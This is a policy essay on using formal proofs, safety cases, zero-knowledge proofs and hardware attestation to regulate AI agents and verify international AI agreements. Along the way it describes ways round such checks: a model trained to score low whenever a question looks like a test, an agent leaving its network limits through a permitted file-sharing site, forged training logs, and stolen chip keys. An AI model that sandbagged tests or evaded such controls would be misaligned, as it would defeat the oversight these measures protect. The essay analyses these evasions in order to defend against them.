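A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, which killed 167 people. Researchers are now adapting them to frontier AI.

A proof fits into a safety case as the evidence for one of its claims. Suppose a developer argues that an agent cannot reach machines outside a list, and that four things could make this false within a year:

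| What could go wrong | Evidence against it | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| The control program lets a forbidden connection through | Tests only | 1% |
| Traffic finds a route around the control program | Inspection and attempted break-ins | 1% |
| The machine runs a different version of the program | Remote attestation | 0.1% |
| A permitted machine passes messages on | Judgement about each address | 2% |

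These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic works for any figures. The chance that at least one of these events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities, 4.1 percent. A proof about the control program brings the first figure close to zero and the total down to 3.1 percent. To reduce the total much further, the developer would have to shorten the list of permitted machines, which is now the largest source of risk. A safety case would show this, whereas a law that required only a proof would let the developer stop after the proof.

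Safety cases can also be poorly prepared. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A proof checker would not have helped, since most of a safety case is ordinary prose, so reviewers have to be willing to reject a bad one.

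### A public library of specifications

If each developer wrote its own specification, regulators would have to review a different one for each developer. Omohundro suggests that an organisation like NIST could write specifications for common security and correctness properties and share them across many uses. Reviewers could then spend months on one specification for network limits, and every developer could prove that its control program meets it.

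The United States already does something similar for cryptography. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, points to FIPS 140, a standard for encryption products. NIST has tested products against it since 1995, and the standard built a market through government purchasing. Taylor, who helped establish NIST's AI safety centre and now heads the company Axiomatic AI, wants the centre to publish AI evaluations that include formal reasoning checks. He also wants federal agencies to require AI suppliers to show which constraints were checked, how, and with what uncertainty. This could start without a new mandate, since agencies can set conditions for what they buy.

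In response to the worry that publishing the tests helps people evade them, Taylor notes that the algorithms protecting federal systems are also public. The comparison fits specifications better than tests. A developer can train a model on published test questions until it passes them without becoming safer. Publishing a specification doesn't create this problem, because the proof has to cover every input.

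Others have called for larger public programmes. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, De Moura (2026) warns that AI now produces software faster than people can verify it, and sees testing and proof as complementary. In *What Happens When the World is Run on Code No One Understands?*, Shafto, Ono and Kominers (2026) want mathematical verification to become a national mission. Britain already has a publicly funded programme. Ammann (2026), in a May 2026 plan for the British research agency ARIA, aims to increase the speed, scale and scope of formal verification, and expects the need for it to spread from software to science and engineering. Such programmes would help a proof mandate most by producing specifications and world models, which companies have less reason to pay for than provers.

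### Liability or prior approval

A government could instead leave developers to choose their own precautions and make them pay for the harm they cause. Omohundro considers this workable, if flawed, for today's AI systems, but expects it to fail for systems as capable as people:

- A victim has to know whom to sue. People have downloaded Meta's open Llama models more than a billion times, and anyone can modify one at home and use it anonymously.
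- The court needs evidence, and an advanced AI system could break into computers and erase the records of what it did.
- Lawsuits take years, and jurors without technical training reach unpredictable verdicts.

Omohundro describes a partial remedy in which cloud companies record a digital fingerprint of each model they run, and social networks and drone makers refuse any AI system without a reliable record of its origin. That would restore liability wherever such checks apply. He still prefers to use provable contracts to prevent the harm.

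His argument is strongest for anonymous users, but a filing duty would not stop them either, since someone who ignores the threat of a lawsuit will also ignore a filing requirement. Prior approval can stop these users only if a chip, cloud provider or network blocks actions that lack a proof. Large developers are easier to identify, though not always immediately. Taylor notes that Hugging Face had detected and contained the July attack five days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

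The bigger problem with large developers is that they may be unable to pay for the damage they cause. For example, a company with $50 billion in assets might have a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $50 billion. But the company can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. If it cares only about money, it will spend no more than that on prevention.

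The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that regulation in advance works better when those who cause harm couldn't pay for it or would probably escape a lawsuit, while liability works better when companies understand their risks better than the regulator does. All of these conditions occur in AI, so it makes sense to use both. Prior approval suits a short list of irreversible actions that a precise specification can cover, and liability suits the rest. A company whose proof was accepted should still be liable if one of the proof's assumptions was false, because otherwise it would have little reason to check them.

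### A model clause

A clause on network access could read:

> A developer may not connect a covered AI agent to an outside network unless (1) a control program decides whether to allow each connection the agent requests; (2) two approved proof checkers have accepted a proof that the control program meets NIST's current specification for network limits; and (3) a safety case shows that the proof's assumptions hold where the agent runs, and that the agent will cause fewer than one catastrophic incident in 10,000 years of operation.

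| Phrase | What it leaves to judgment |
|---|---|
| "covered AI agent" | Whether computing power, tested ability or access to the outside world brings an agent under the law. |
| "outside network" | Whether a disk shared with another team counts, or the company's own server for downloading software. |
| "every connection" | Whether engineers have found all the routes out. A proof about the control program can't show this. |
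| "approved proof checkers" | Which checkers to approve, and what happens to old proofs when someone finds a flaw in one. |
| "NIST's current specification" | Whether it rules out the connections that matter, and how long developers have to adapt when it changes. |
| "the assumptions of the proof hold" | How much inspection is enough. |
| "catastrophic incident" | Which harms count, and whether the agent has to be the main cause. |
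| "one in 10,000 years" | Whether the world model behind the estimate is credible, and whether the limit covers one copy of the agent or all of them together. |

The clause leaves no room for judgment about whether the checkers accept the proof. In a dispute, a court could have the checkers run again, which usually takes much less time than hearing expert testimony. Every other question under the law needs the same kind of regulator as any other safety law.

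SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the companies it applies to, so a developer in a hurry might treat it as a fee. The clause therefore forbids the connection itself, and a regulator should be able to order the developer to cut it.

### Compliance without safety

Industry may write the specifications. In a Common Criteria evaluation, the product's maker chooses which security claims to submit. Microsoft obtained an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000 against requirements that assumed users were not hostile and attempts to break in would be only casual. The certificate was valid but of little help to anyone who planned to connect the computer to the internet.

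A specification can also be wrong about the world, which *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* calls the "world-spec gap". In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a flight-control function pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. Its designers had specified this behavior, so a proof that the code met the specification would have succeeded. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees and did not fully understand the function.

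AI regulators start with less experience than aviation regulators had. Taylor writes that NIST's original AI safety team had neither the money nor the access to work inside the leading companies. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for advanced hacking ability and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, as outside assessors.

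Regulators also need enough people to read specifications. If each specification takes 130 hours to read, like the trusted part of Google's proof about Signal, ten reviewers who each work 1,500 hours a year could read about 115 in that time. That may be enough if developers share specifications from a public library, since a new version of a program can often keep the old specification, but not if every company writes its own for every product.

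A developer could also prove something true but useless, for instance that its control program never divides by zero. A subtler example is a proof that an agent contacts only listed addresses, even though the list includes a public file-sharing site through which the agent can reach anyone. Regulators can look for such weaknesses by testing the specification. They could break the control program on purpose in 100 ways that would let an agent out, and count how many of the broken versions still satisfy the specification. If 30 do, the specification misses 30 ways out. They could also check the records of a real incident, such as the attack on Hugging Face, to see whether the specification would have forbidden it. If not, the developer's proof wouldn't protect against the same attack.

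## Using proofs to verify an international agreement

Unlike a domestic regulator, a government that suspects a rival state of breaking an agreement usually cannot send inspectors into a company's offices or order the company to disconnect a system. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that proofs could help, because states with little trust in each other can each run their own proof checker on the same proof.

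Omohundro goes further and expects provable contracts to deliver "trusted results from untrusted AGIs running on untrusted hardware in untrusted countries". Suppose France needs a program to control the gates of a dam, and the best AI system for the job belongs to a rival. France sends a specification, receives a program with a proof that it meets the specification, and checks the proof at home. France still needs its own secure hardware to check the proof and run the program, as Omohundro acknowledges.

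This works because France only wants the program. A treaty usually concerns everything the rival's machines do, including whether they are training a model above an agreed size. A proof attached to one result is no evidence about the machines' other work, and this is the main reason treaties are hard to verify.

### Logical proofs, zero-knowledge proofs and attestations

In discussions of AI treaties, "proof" refers to three kinds of evidence. One is a logical proof, which is a machine-checkable proof about a program. It holds whether or not anyone runs the program.

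A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In AI, the statement is usually that a particular computation took place, for example that a model with a given digital fingerprint produced a given answer to a prompt. The model itself stays secret. Such a proof is not evidence that the model is safe, because a dangerous model that runs exactly as declared also gets a valid proof.

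An attestation is a statement, signed by a chip, of which software the chip has loaded. It is not a mathematical proof, and it is only as reliable as the chip and the secret key inside it.

| Evidence | What it establishes | Cost for a large AI model | A treaty rule it could serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical proof | A program meets its specification on every input. | Cheap to check, but nobody can produce one for the network itself. | Agents reach outside machines only through a control program that enforces an agreed list. |
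| Zero-knowledge proof | Someone ran the declared computation on data fixed in advance. | Often hundreds to thousands of times the cost of the computation. | No state deploys a model that scores above a limit on an agreed test. |
| Attestation | A chip holding a certain key reports that it loaded certain software. | Small. | Declared data centres run only registered software. |

A treaty could combine logical proofs, zero-knowledge proofs and hardware attestation. Suppose it requires all AI agents to act through a control program, and one state wants to keep the program's code secret. The state publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the code, along with a zero-knowledge proof that a checker accepted a logical proof that the program with that fingerprint complies with the treaty. Omohundro notes that zero-knowledge versions of general provers like Lean already exist. Finally, the chips in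 the data centre attest that they have loaded the program with the same fingerprint. A rival state now has evidence that a compliant program controls these agents, without having seen its code. This evidence is worth little if the agents can bypass the control program, or if the state runs other agents at a site the rival doesn't know about.

### How to check a computation without repeating it

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and each number in the result is a long sum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes sumcheck, the method that most zero-knowledge provers for large models use to check such sums. As a small example, let *g*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 2*x* + 3*xy*, and suppose a state claims that the values of *g* add up to 11 over the four cases in which *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1.

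1. The state adds up the two cases for *y*, leaves *x* open, and sends the inspector the resulting formula, 2 + 7*x*. The inspector tries *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, gets 2 and 9, and confirms that they add up to 11.
2. The inspector picks a random value for *x*, say 5. The formula gives 37, so the state must now show that *g*(5, *y*) adds up to 37 over the two cases for *y*.
3. The state sends the formula 11 + 15*y*. The inspector tries *y* = 0 and *y* = 1, gets 11 and 26, and confirms that they add up to 37.
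4. The inspector picks a random value for *y*, say 4. The formula gives 71. The inspector computes *g*(5, 4) directly and also gets 71.

If the state had claimed a total of 12, it would have had to send a wrong formula in step 1, because the right one gives 11. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the wrong formula would almost certainly give a wrong value at a random *x*. The state would then have to defend that wrong value until step 4, where the inspector computes the real one. Many provers draw the random numbers from more than 2^250 possibilities, so the chance that a false claim passes is negligible. Each extra round doubles the number of terms that can be checked, so 30 rounds can check a sum of about a billion terms.

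In practice, *g* depends on the model's secret weights, the numbers a network learns in training. The state therefore commits to the weights beforehand by publishing a fingerprint that no other weights will match. In the last step, it reveals only one value calculated from the weights, with evidence that it fits the fingerprint. Random masking keeps the other messages from revealing the weights. For operations that aren't sums, the state proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table of correct pairs.

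Producing a proof takes the state a great deal of computation, though the inspector can check it with little. AI chips are fast because they multiply 8- or 16-bit numbers, whereas many provers need numbers of about 256 bits. The prover must also account for every intermediate value in the computation. Xia and colleagues measured proving times for a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Proving one layer took 249 to 341 times as long as running it. At that speed, proving all 32 layers for a 2,048-token prompt would take about 25 minutes. Fine-tuning takes less compute when it trains only a small add-on and leaves the main model fixed, but proving one step of it took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as running the step. At 5,000 times, proving every step of a three-month training run on the same chips would take 1,250 years.

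Proofs about individual answers may become practical much sooner. The company Attestable reports proving 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single chip, according to Xia and colleagues. Provers like Attestable's save time by working directly with the 8-bit whole numbers that AI chips handle well.

The prover's own code can also be wrong. Xia and colleagues tested a version of one prover in which someone could change the model's weights and the proof would still pass, because the code did not tie the weights to the claim. A treaty partner that relied on that version could have accepted proofs about the wrong model. The proof checker in such a system has a precise purpose, so states could reasonably demand a logical proof that it works.

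### Proving a test score instead of a training history

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoid the cost of proving a whole training run by proving only how the finished model scores on a test. The order of events matters:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure, for example how much probability the model gives to refusing dangerous requests.
2. The developer commits to the model's weights.
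3. The auditor reveals the test questions.
4. The developer proves the committed model's score on them.

The auditor reveals the questions only after the weights are fixed, so the developer can't train the model on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. These times don't depend on how long the training lasted. Kaizen, an earlier system that proves the training itself, needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of a much smaller image classifier.

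Two states could use this method to enforce a limit on how well deployed models can answer questions about weapons. But a developer who wants a low score can train a model to answer badly whenever a question looks like a test, and the proof of the low score would still be valid. A state could also deploy a different model from the one it committed to. To rule that out, it would have to prove that its public answers come from the committed model, and the other state would have to know every place where it runs a model. Enforcing a limit on training itself, such as a ban on certain data, requires evidence about the training history.

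### Rechecking random parts of a training log

Inspectors can get that evidence with much less computation by repeating a small part of the training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes how this could work between states. Suppose a treaty bans training large models on data about dangerous viruses. One state trains a model and divides the log of the run into 100,000 segments. Each segment contains the weights at its start and end, and the data and code used in between.

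1. During training, the state publishes a fingerprint of each segment, so it can't rewrite the log later.
2. After training, each state contributes part of a random number, which selects 300 segments. Neither state can steer the choice.
3. The first state loads those segments into a computing cluster that both states guard. Software there checks them against the fingerprints, runs them again, compares the final weights, and searches the data for banned material.
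4. The cluster reports only whether the segments passed.

If 1 percent of the segments are false, each check has a 99 percent chance of missing them. The chance that 300 checks find at least one is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. This figure depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the length of the log. The inspectors repeat only 0.3 percent of the training. Zero-knowledge proofs for the same 300 segments, at 5,000 times the computing needed to run them, would take 15 times as much computing as the entire training run.

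Sampling is much worse at finding rare violations. If 0.1 percent of the segments are false, 300 checks have only a 26 percent chance of finding one, and the inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to reach 95 percent. If a single segment is false, the chance with 300 checks is 0.3 percent. The method therefore suits rules about most of a training run better than a ban on any use of certain data.

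A state can exploit this weakness by joining the logs of two different runs. Every segment then passes except the one at the join. Baker and colleagues recommend adding tests that take little compute, so that inspectors can apply them to all 100,000 segments. One test checks that the weights don't change suddenly from one segment to the next. Another checks that the model performs better on data it has just trained on than on data it hasn't seen.

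Another trick is to write "training" code that doesn't train anything and simply copies in finished weights hidden in the data. Running a segment again would reproduce the result perfectly. One defence is to require that the code update the weights *W* only by a rule of the form

*W*₍ᵢ₊₁₎ = *W*ᵢ + *u*(*g*₁, …, *g*ᵢ).

Here each *g* is a gradient, which measures how small changes to the weights would affect the model's error, and *u* is a short formula. A state could supply a logical proof that its training code always has this form. Baker and colleagues list formal verification as one way to audit such code, but warn that it may force engineers to write in a restrictive style.

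AI chips also don't always produce exactly the same numbers when they repeat a computation. Inspectors must therefore accept small differences, and a clever cheat may be able to pass off a violation as one of them.

### Undeclared data centres

All these methods start from a computation that the state has declared. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that a state can show it has an AI capability by using it, but will struggle to show that it doesn't have one. A logical proof that a country has no secret data centre would need a world model that lists every building where one could be, and the other side would doubt that the list was complete.

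Arms control has had the same problem. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines five security agreements. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then found violations. Defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which violated a treaty that had no inspections. The United States later rejected a proposal to add verification to that treaty, partly to protect companies' secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs could address that objection for declared AI work, but they would not have revealed either secret programme.

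The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members stronger inspection rights than most treaties do. One member can request an inspection of another at 12 hours' notice, and the other may not refuse. But even strong inspection rights work only while states honour them. Russia stopped inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023. Russia and the United States both said they would keep to the treaty's warhead limits, but each found it harder to confirm that the other did.

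Where arms control succeeded, inspectors often had something simple to measure. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but permitted the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from their warheads. AI has no equivalent measurement. Baker and colleagues write that a data centre's power use may reveal whether it is training a model or serving users, but this is too coarse to show whether the training breaks a rule.

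The main substitute is to count chips. Inspectors could track high-end AI chips from production to destruction and compare their computing capacity with what the state has declared. Suppose a state owns a million such chips and inspectors can account for 97 percent of their capacity. The rest equals the capacity of 30,000 chips. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI as the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months, so the state could run a large secret project on the unaccounted capacity. To reduce that capacity to the equivalent of 3,000 chips, inspectors would have to account for 99.7 percent. This method would miss smaller uses of AI entirely.

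A cheating state will choose whichever violation is hardest to detect. If the training-log check catches 95 percent of false logs but a secret data centre has a 30 percent chance of discovery, the state will build the data centre. The treaty then has a detection rate of 30 percent, and replacing the log check with a flawless mathematical proof would not raise it.

For this reason Baker and colleagues recommend up to six layers of verification: security features in AI chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors that measure quantities such as power, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. If each layer had a 40 percent chance of detecting a violation, and the layers were independent, the chance that at least one would detect it would be 1 − 0.6^6, or about 95 percent. But the layers are only partly independent. For example, a state that staffs its secret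 project with a few loyalists weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

Large AI projects still need many people, any of whom could report a violation to inspectors. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Projects will need fewer people as AI does more of the work. A state could hide a data centre from satellites by building it under water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether heat, sound or cameras could reveal one. Baker and colleagues note that few companies have ever built such a facility, so a state that tried would risk being reported by informants inside those companies.

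### Whether the measured machine is the real one

Evidence about a declared data centre can also describe the wrong machine. If a state extracts the secret key from a chip, another computer can sign attestations as if it were that chip, while the chip trains something else. Low-budget researchers have broken the security features of leading chipmakers, according to Baker and colleagues, and a government could spend far more. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on a key inside the chip, but it doesn't show where the computation ran or what else the machine was doing.

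Harack and colleagues propose that either the AI chips or special devices in the network publish fingerprints of all the code and data that a data centre handles. The state being inspected would later take the actual code and data to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and secured. Software there would check that they match the fingerprints and run the other side's secret tests, and only the results would leave the building. Inspectors would examine the hardware in every data centre involved and then monitor it continuously, so that nobody could swap a machine or add a cable.

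The shared cluster in the plan by Baker and colleagues has an inner and an outer room. The inspecting state supplies and runs the computers in the inner room. The inspected state guards the outer room, searches people as they leave, and may block radio signals. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to record traffic between a data centre and the outside world. As the title suggests, this would not require a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to work out from the records whether the computing complied with the treaty.

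Many ideal verification methods don't exist yet, but Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that physical access can often replace them. Inspectors who are allowed to walk through a data centre and follow its cables can rely less on cryptography.

Logical proofs have a small role in these plans. Harack and colleagues mention provably safe AI as one technique that a treaty might treat as especially safe. Baker and colleagues suggest formally verifying narrow parts of the inspection system's own software, once provers have improved. Provers improved greatly in 2026, and verifying those parts now looks like the best use of logical proofs in a treaty.

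A host state may fear that a device recording its data centre's traffic will leak its model, while the other state may fear that the device will miss something. Two claims would address these fears: the device sends out at most 256 bits an hour, and its fingerprints cover every message that passes through it. At 256 bits an hour, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 3.6 million years. Both claims are precise, and the device's program can be small. Each state could check proofs of both claims with its own checker, even if the other had designed the device.

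The states would still have to confirm that the installed devices match the design in the proof. A full examination can destroy the chip, so inspectors can only examine a sample. If 5 percent of the devices were rigged, inspectors who took apart 59 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one rigged device. If a single rigged device is enough to leak the model, sampling offers little protection, and the states would need to watch the devices being made.

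### AI agents that obey a treaty

As AI agents take over research and engineering, a secret AI project will depend on them as much as on human staff. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could require their AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Legal scholars have proposed a broader version, called treaty-following AI, in which agents consult a treaty's text and refuse any task that would break it. This idea is attractive because it could work inside an undeclared data centre, which would have no inspectors or sensors.

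However, nobody can prove that a neural network will obey a treaty. Treaties contain phrases such as "peaceful purposes" that have no formal definition, and their meaning can depend on facts the agent doesn't have. A government could divide a banned project into tasks that each look harmless. It could also retrain the agents to drop the restriction, since it controls their weights. Baker and colleagues accept this last point but reply that people would have to do the retraining, and any of them might report it.

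States could verify two narrower claims. A zero-knowledge proof could show that an answer came from a model that both sides had tested, although a state could still run other models elsewhere. A provable contract could enforce clauses with a precise meaning, such as a rule that no agent may start a training run above a certain size without a registration number. The contract would block a forbidden run even if someone had retrained the agent or the agent had misread the treaty.

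AI agents could also serve as inspectors. Human inspectors remember the secrets they see, but a state could erase an AI inspector's memory after each visit. Baker and colleagues consider it unclear when AI systems will be reliable enough for this, and both states would have to trust the model.

### Fast checks and slow preparation

Checking evidence is quick once a verification system exists. Checking a zero-knowledge proof takes from a fraction of a second to about 40 seconds in most of the cases above. Rerunning 300 of the 100,000 segments in a three-month training run would take about six and a half hours on a cluster as large as the original, or 27 days on a cluster one-hundredth the size.

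Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. They think states could design and install network devices in as little as several months of focused work, but that new security features in AI chips would take several years to spread. The strictest form of verification might need a sensor on every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

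Inspections by people could begin much sooner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection of data centres as possible now, although it is labour-intensive and leaves gaps between visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes remote video inspections to check whether exported chips are where their buyers say they are. The United States could use these to enforce its export rules, and the experience would show which methods might work for a treaty. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes an international body that combines inspections like the IAEA's with checks built into chips. A state that broke the rules for the first time would have to correct the problem and accept closer monitoring.

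A treaty signed in a hurry would therefore have to rely at first on inspectors, informants and intelligence agencies, and could add proofs as the equipment arrived. Developers could publish fingerprints of their training logs today at very little cost, without waiting for that equipment. Xia and colleagues recommend this approach of committing to a computation first and proving it later. If nobody records the fingerprints during training, inspectors who arrive years later will have no way to tell an original log from a forged one.

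## Whether a mandate could be in place before a fast takeoff

A full proof mandate needs specifications, provers, a law and secure hardware. A mandate between states also needs a treaty and ways to verify it. Some of these parts exist and others are years away. How long the work takes depends on how many parts governments can prepare at once, and the time available depends on how soon AI does most AI research by itself.

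### How long each part takes

Provers for small control programs are ready, since AI systems proved theorems about comparable programs within weeks in 2026. Provers for large neural networks don't exist, and nobody has a credible date for them.

It is harder to predict how long specifications will take. The FRONTIER Act would allow only 180 days for its minimum requirements. NIST took more than seven years to produce its first standards for quantum-resistant encryption, from its call for candidate methods in December 2016 to publication in August 2024, but that work included inventing new mathematics and spending years trying to break it. A specification for network limits is much narrower, and a year is a reasonable guess.

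Laws vary even more in how long they take. A California senator introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. The EU's AI Act needed more than five years to get from the Commission's proposal to enforceable duties for general-purpose models. The US Congress can move quickly after a shock. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate accounting became law less than eight months after the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. But the act's best-known requirement, an audit of each company's internal controls, first applied to large companies 27 months after it became law.

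The November 2026 elections improved the prospects for a federal law. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) considers strong AI legislation much more likely now, but President Trump would still have to sign it. Two weeks after the election, Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposes robust regulation of AI. Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto, and the next president takes office in January 2029. California could act sooner, unless Congress preempts state AI laws.

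Treaties are quick to negotiate when they need no new verification. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in under two weeks to ban nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. New START, which did include inspections, took 22 months from the decision to negotiate until it entered into force, even though its negotiators could draw on decades of earlier treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate.

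For AI, the means of verifying a treaty come later than its text. Harack and colleagues allow five years for data-centre rules. They rate an agreement between states to detect AI emergencies and respond together as unverifiable now and only "maybe" verifiable after the same five years. This is the agreement that states would most want in a fast takeoff. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test a version of the FlexHEG guarantee processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. But they warn that most verification methods need years of research first, and that some of this work has to happen in sequence, so more money cannot speed that part up much.

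The table turns these figures into a schedule. It assumes that all the work starts in January 2027 and that the president signs a bill as quickly as happened after Enron.

| Part | Has to wait for | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|
| Provers for small control programs | Nothing | Ready now |
| Specification for network limits | Nothing | January 2028 |
| California law in effect | Nothing | January 2028 |
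| Federal law signed | Nothing | September 2027 |
| Federal rules written | The law | March 2028 |
| Federal duty binds developers | Rules and specification | September 2028, or December 2029 at the pace of Sarbanes-Oxley |
| Guarantee processor ready to fit to existing chips | Nothing | End of 2028 |
| Treaty in force | Agreement between the main powers | November 2028 |
| Reliable verification of data-centre computing | New hardware and research | January 2032 |

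Most of these steps can run in parallel. Domestically, the slowest are getting the law through Congress and giving developers time to comply. If nobody began writing specifications until the law had passed, that work would become the limiting step instead and would move the first federal date from September 2028 to about March 2029. A veto that Congress could not override would move the date to September 2030. For an international agreement, verification research is the slowest step by a wide margin.

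### How fast compliant chips would replace old ones

A chip that refuses unproved code only matters once enough of the world's AI runs on such chips. Suppose that from some date every new AI chip complies, that nobody retires an old one, and that installed computing power doubles every nine months. If the stock starts at 1, it reaches 2^(*t*/9) after *t* months, and 1 unit of that is still old. The compliant share is therefore

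1 − 2^(−*t*/9),

or 50 percent after 9 months, 75 percent after 18 and 94 percent after 36.

The nine-month figure comes from Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, an estimate for the research group Epoch AI. It describes the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, whereas the formula needs the growth of the whole stock. If sales grow steadily for long enough, the stock ends up growing at the same rate. Two other Epoch estimates allow a check. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the growth in total computing capacity at 2.6 times a year, which means a doubling every 8.7 months. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found faster growth over the longer period since 2022. Epoch AI also sees hints of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. The result doesn't change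 much across this range:

| Installed power doubles every | Compliant after 9 months | After 18 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 59% | 83% | 97% |
| 9 months | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 12 months | 41% | 65% | 88% |

These percentages make the mandate look stronger than it would be, because a developer who wanted to avoid the gate could keep using its old chips. When 94 percent of computing power complies, the total is 16 times larger than at the start, and all the old chips still exist. They also become more useful as developers learn to train models with less computing. i-SCOOP's *From AGI to ASI*, a summary of a Google DeepMind report, puts that gain at threefold or more a year. After three years, the old chips could do work that would have needed 27 times as many at the start.

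Delay makes this worse because the old stock keeps growing until compliant chips go on sale. If sales start in two years, the old stock will by then be about six times its present size, and the 50 percent mark will be 33 months from now instead of 9. Each nine months of delay doubles the computing power that stays outside the mandate until somebody retires or modifies it.

For this reason, a processor that engineers can add to existing chips would help more than a better one that works only with new chips. A law could also require large data centres to install the add-on processor or switch off their old chips by a fixed date. Even without a treaty, such a law in the United States could cover much of the world's AI computing power. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about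 10 percent to China.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The most detailed public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After examining Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewing about 15 employees, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

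Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that faster progress on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to messier work. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its forecasts sharply in response. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's figures to mean that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as otherwise. This is consistent with counting 80 percent of the extra 0.9, which is about 0.7. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than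 give up its AI ones. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Their simplest extrapolation assumes that progress continues at its recent rate, without accelerating further, and puts the arrival of a superhuman researcher in the second half of 2027. Extrapolating from staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives a date of mid-2028. These methods are less independent than they look, because most of them start from data about one company.

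The group's forecasts have also shifted a lot. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the group's AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change. At that point, the group's most bullish member put the chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029 at 50 percent. Three months later, the whole group thought 2027 was likely. A government can't plan around a date that shifts by a year in one autumn, so it needs measures that would help on several possible dates.

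Google DeepMind's evidence seems to conflict with METR's. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that on 29 November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities.

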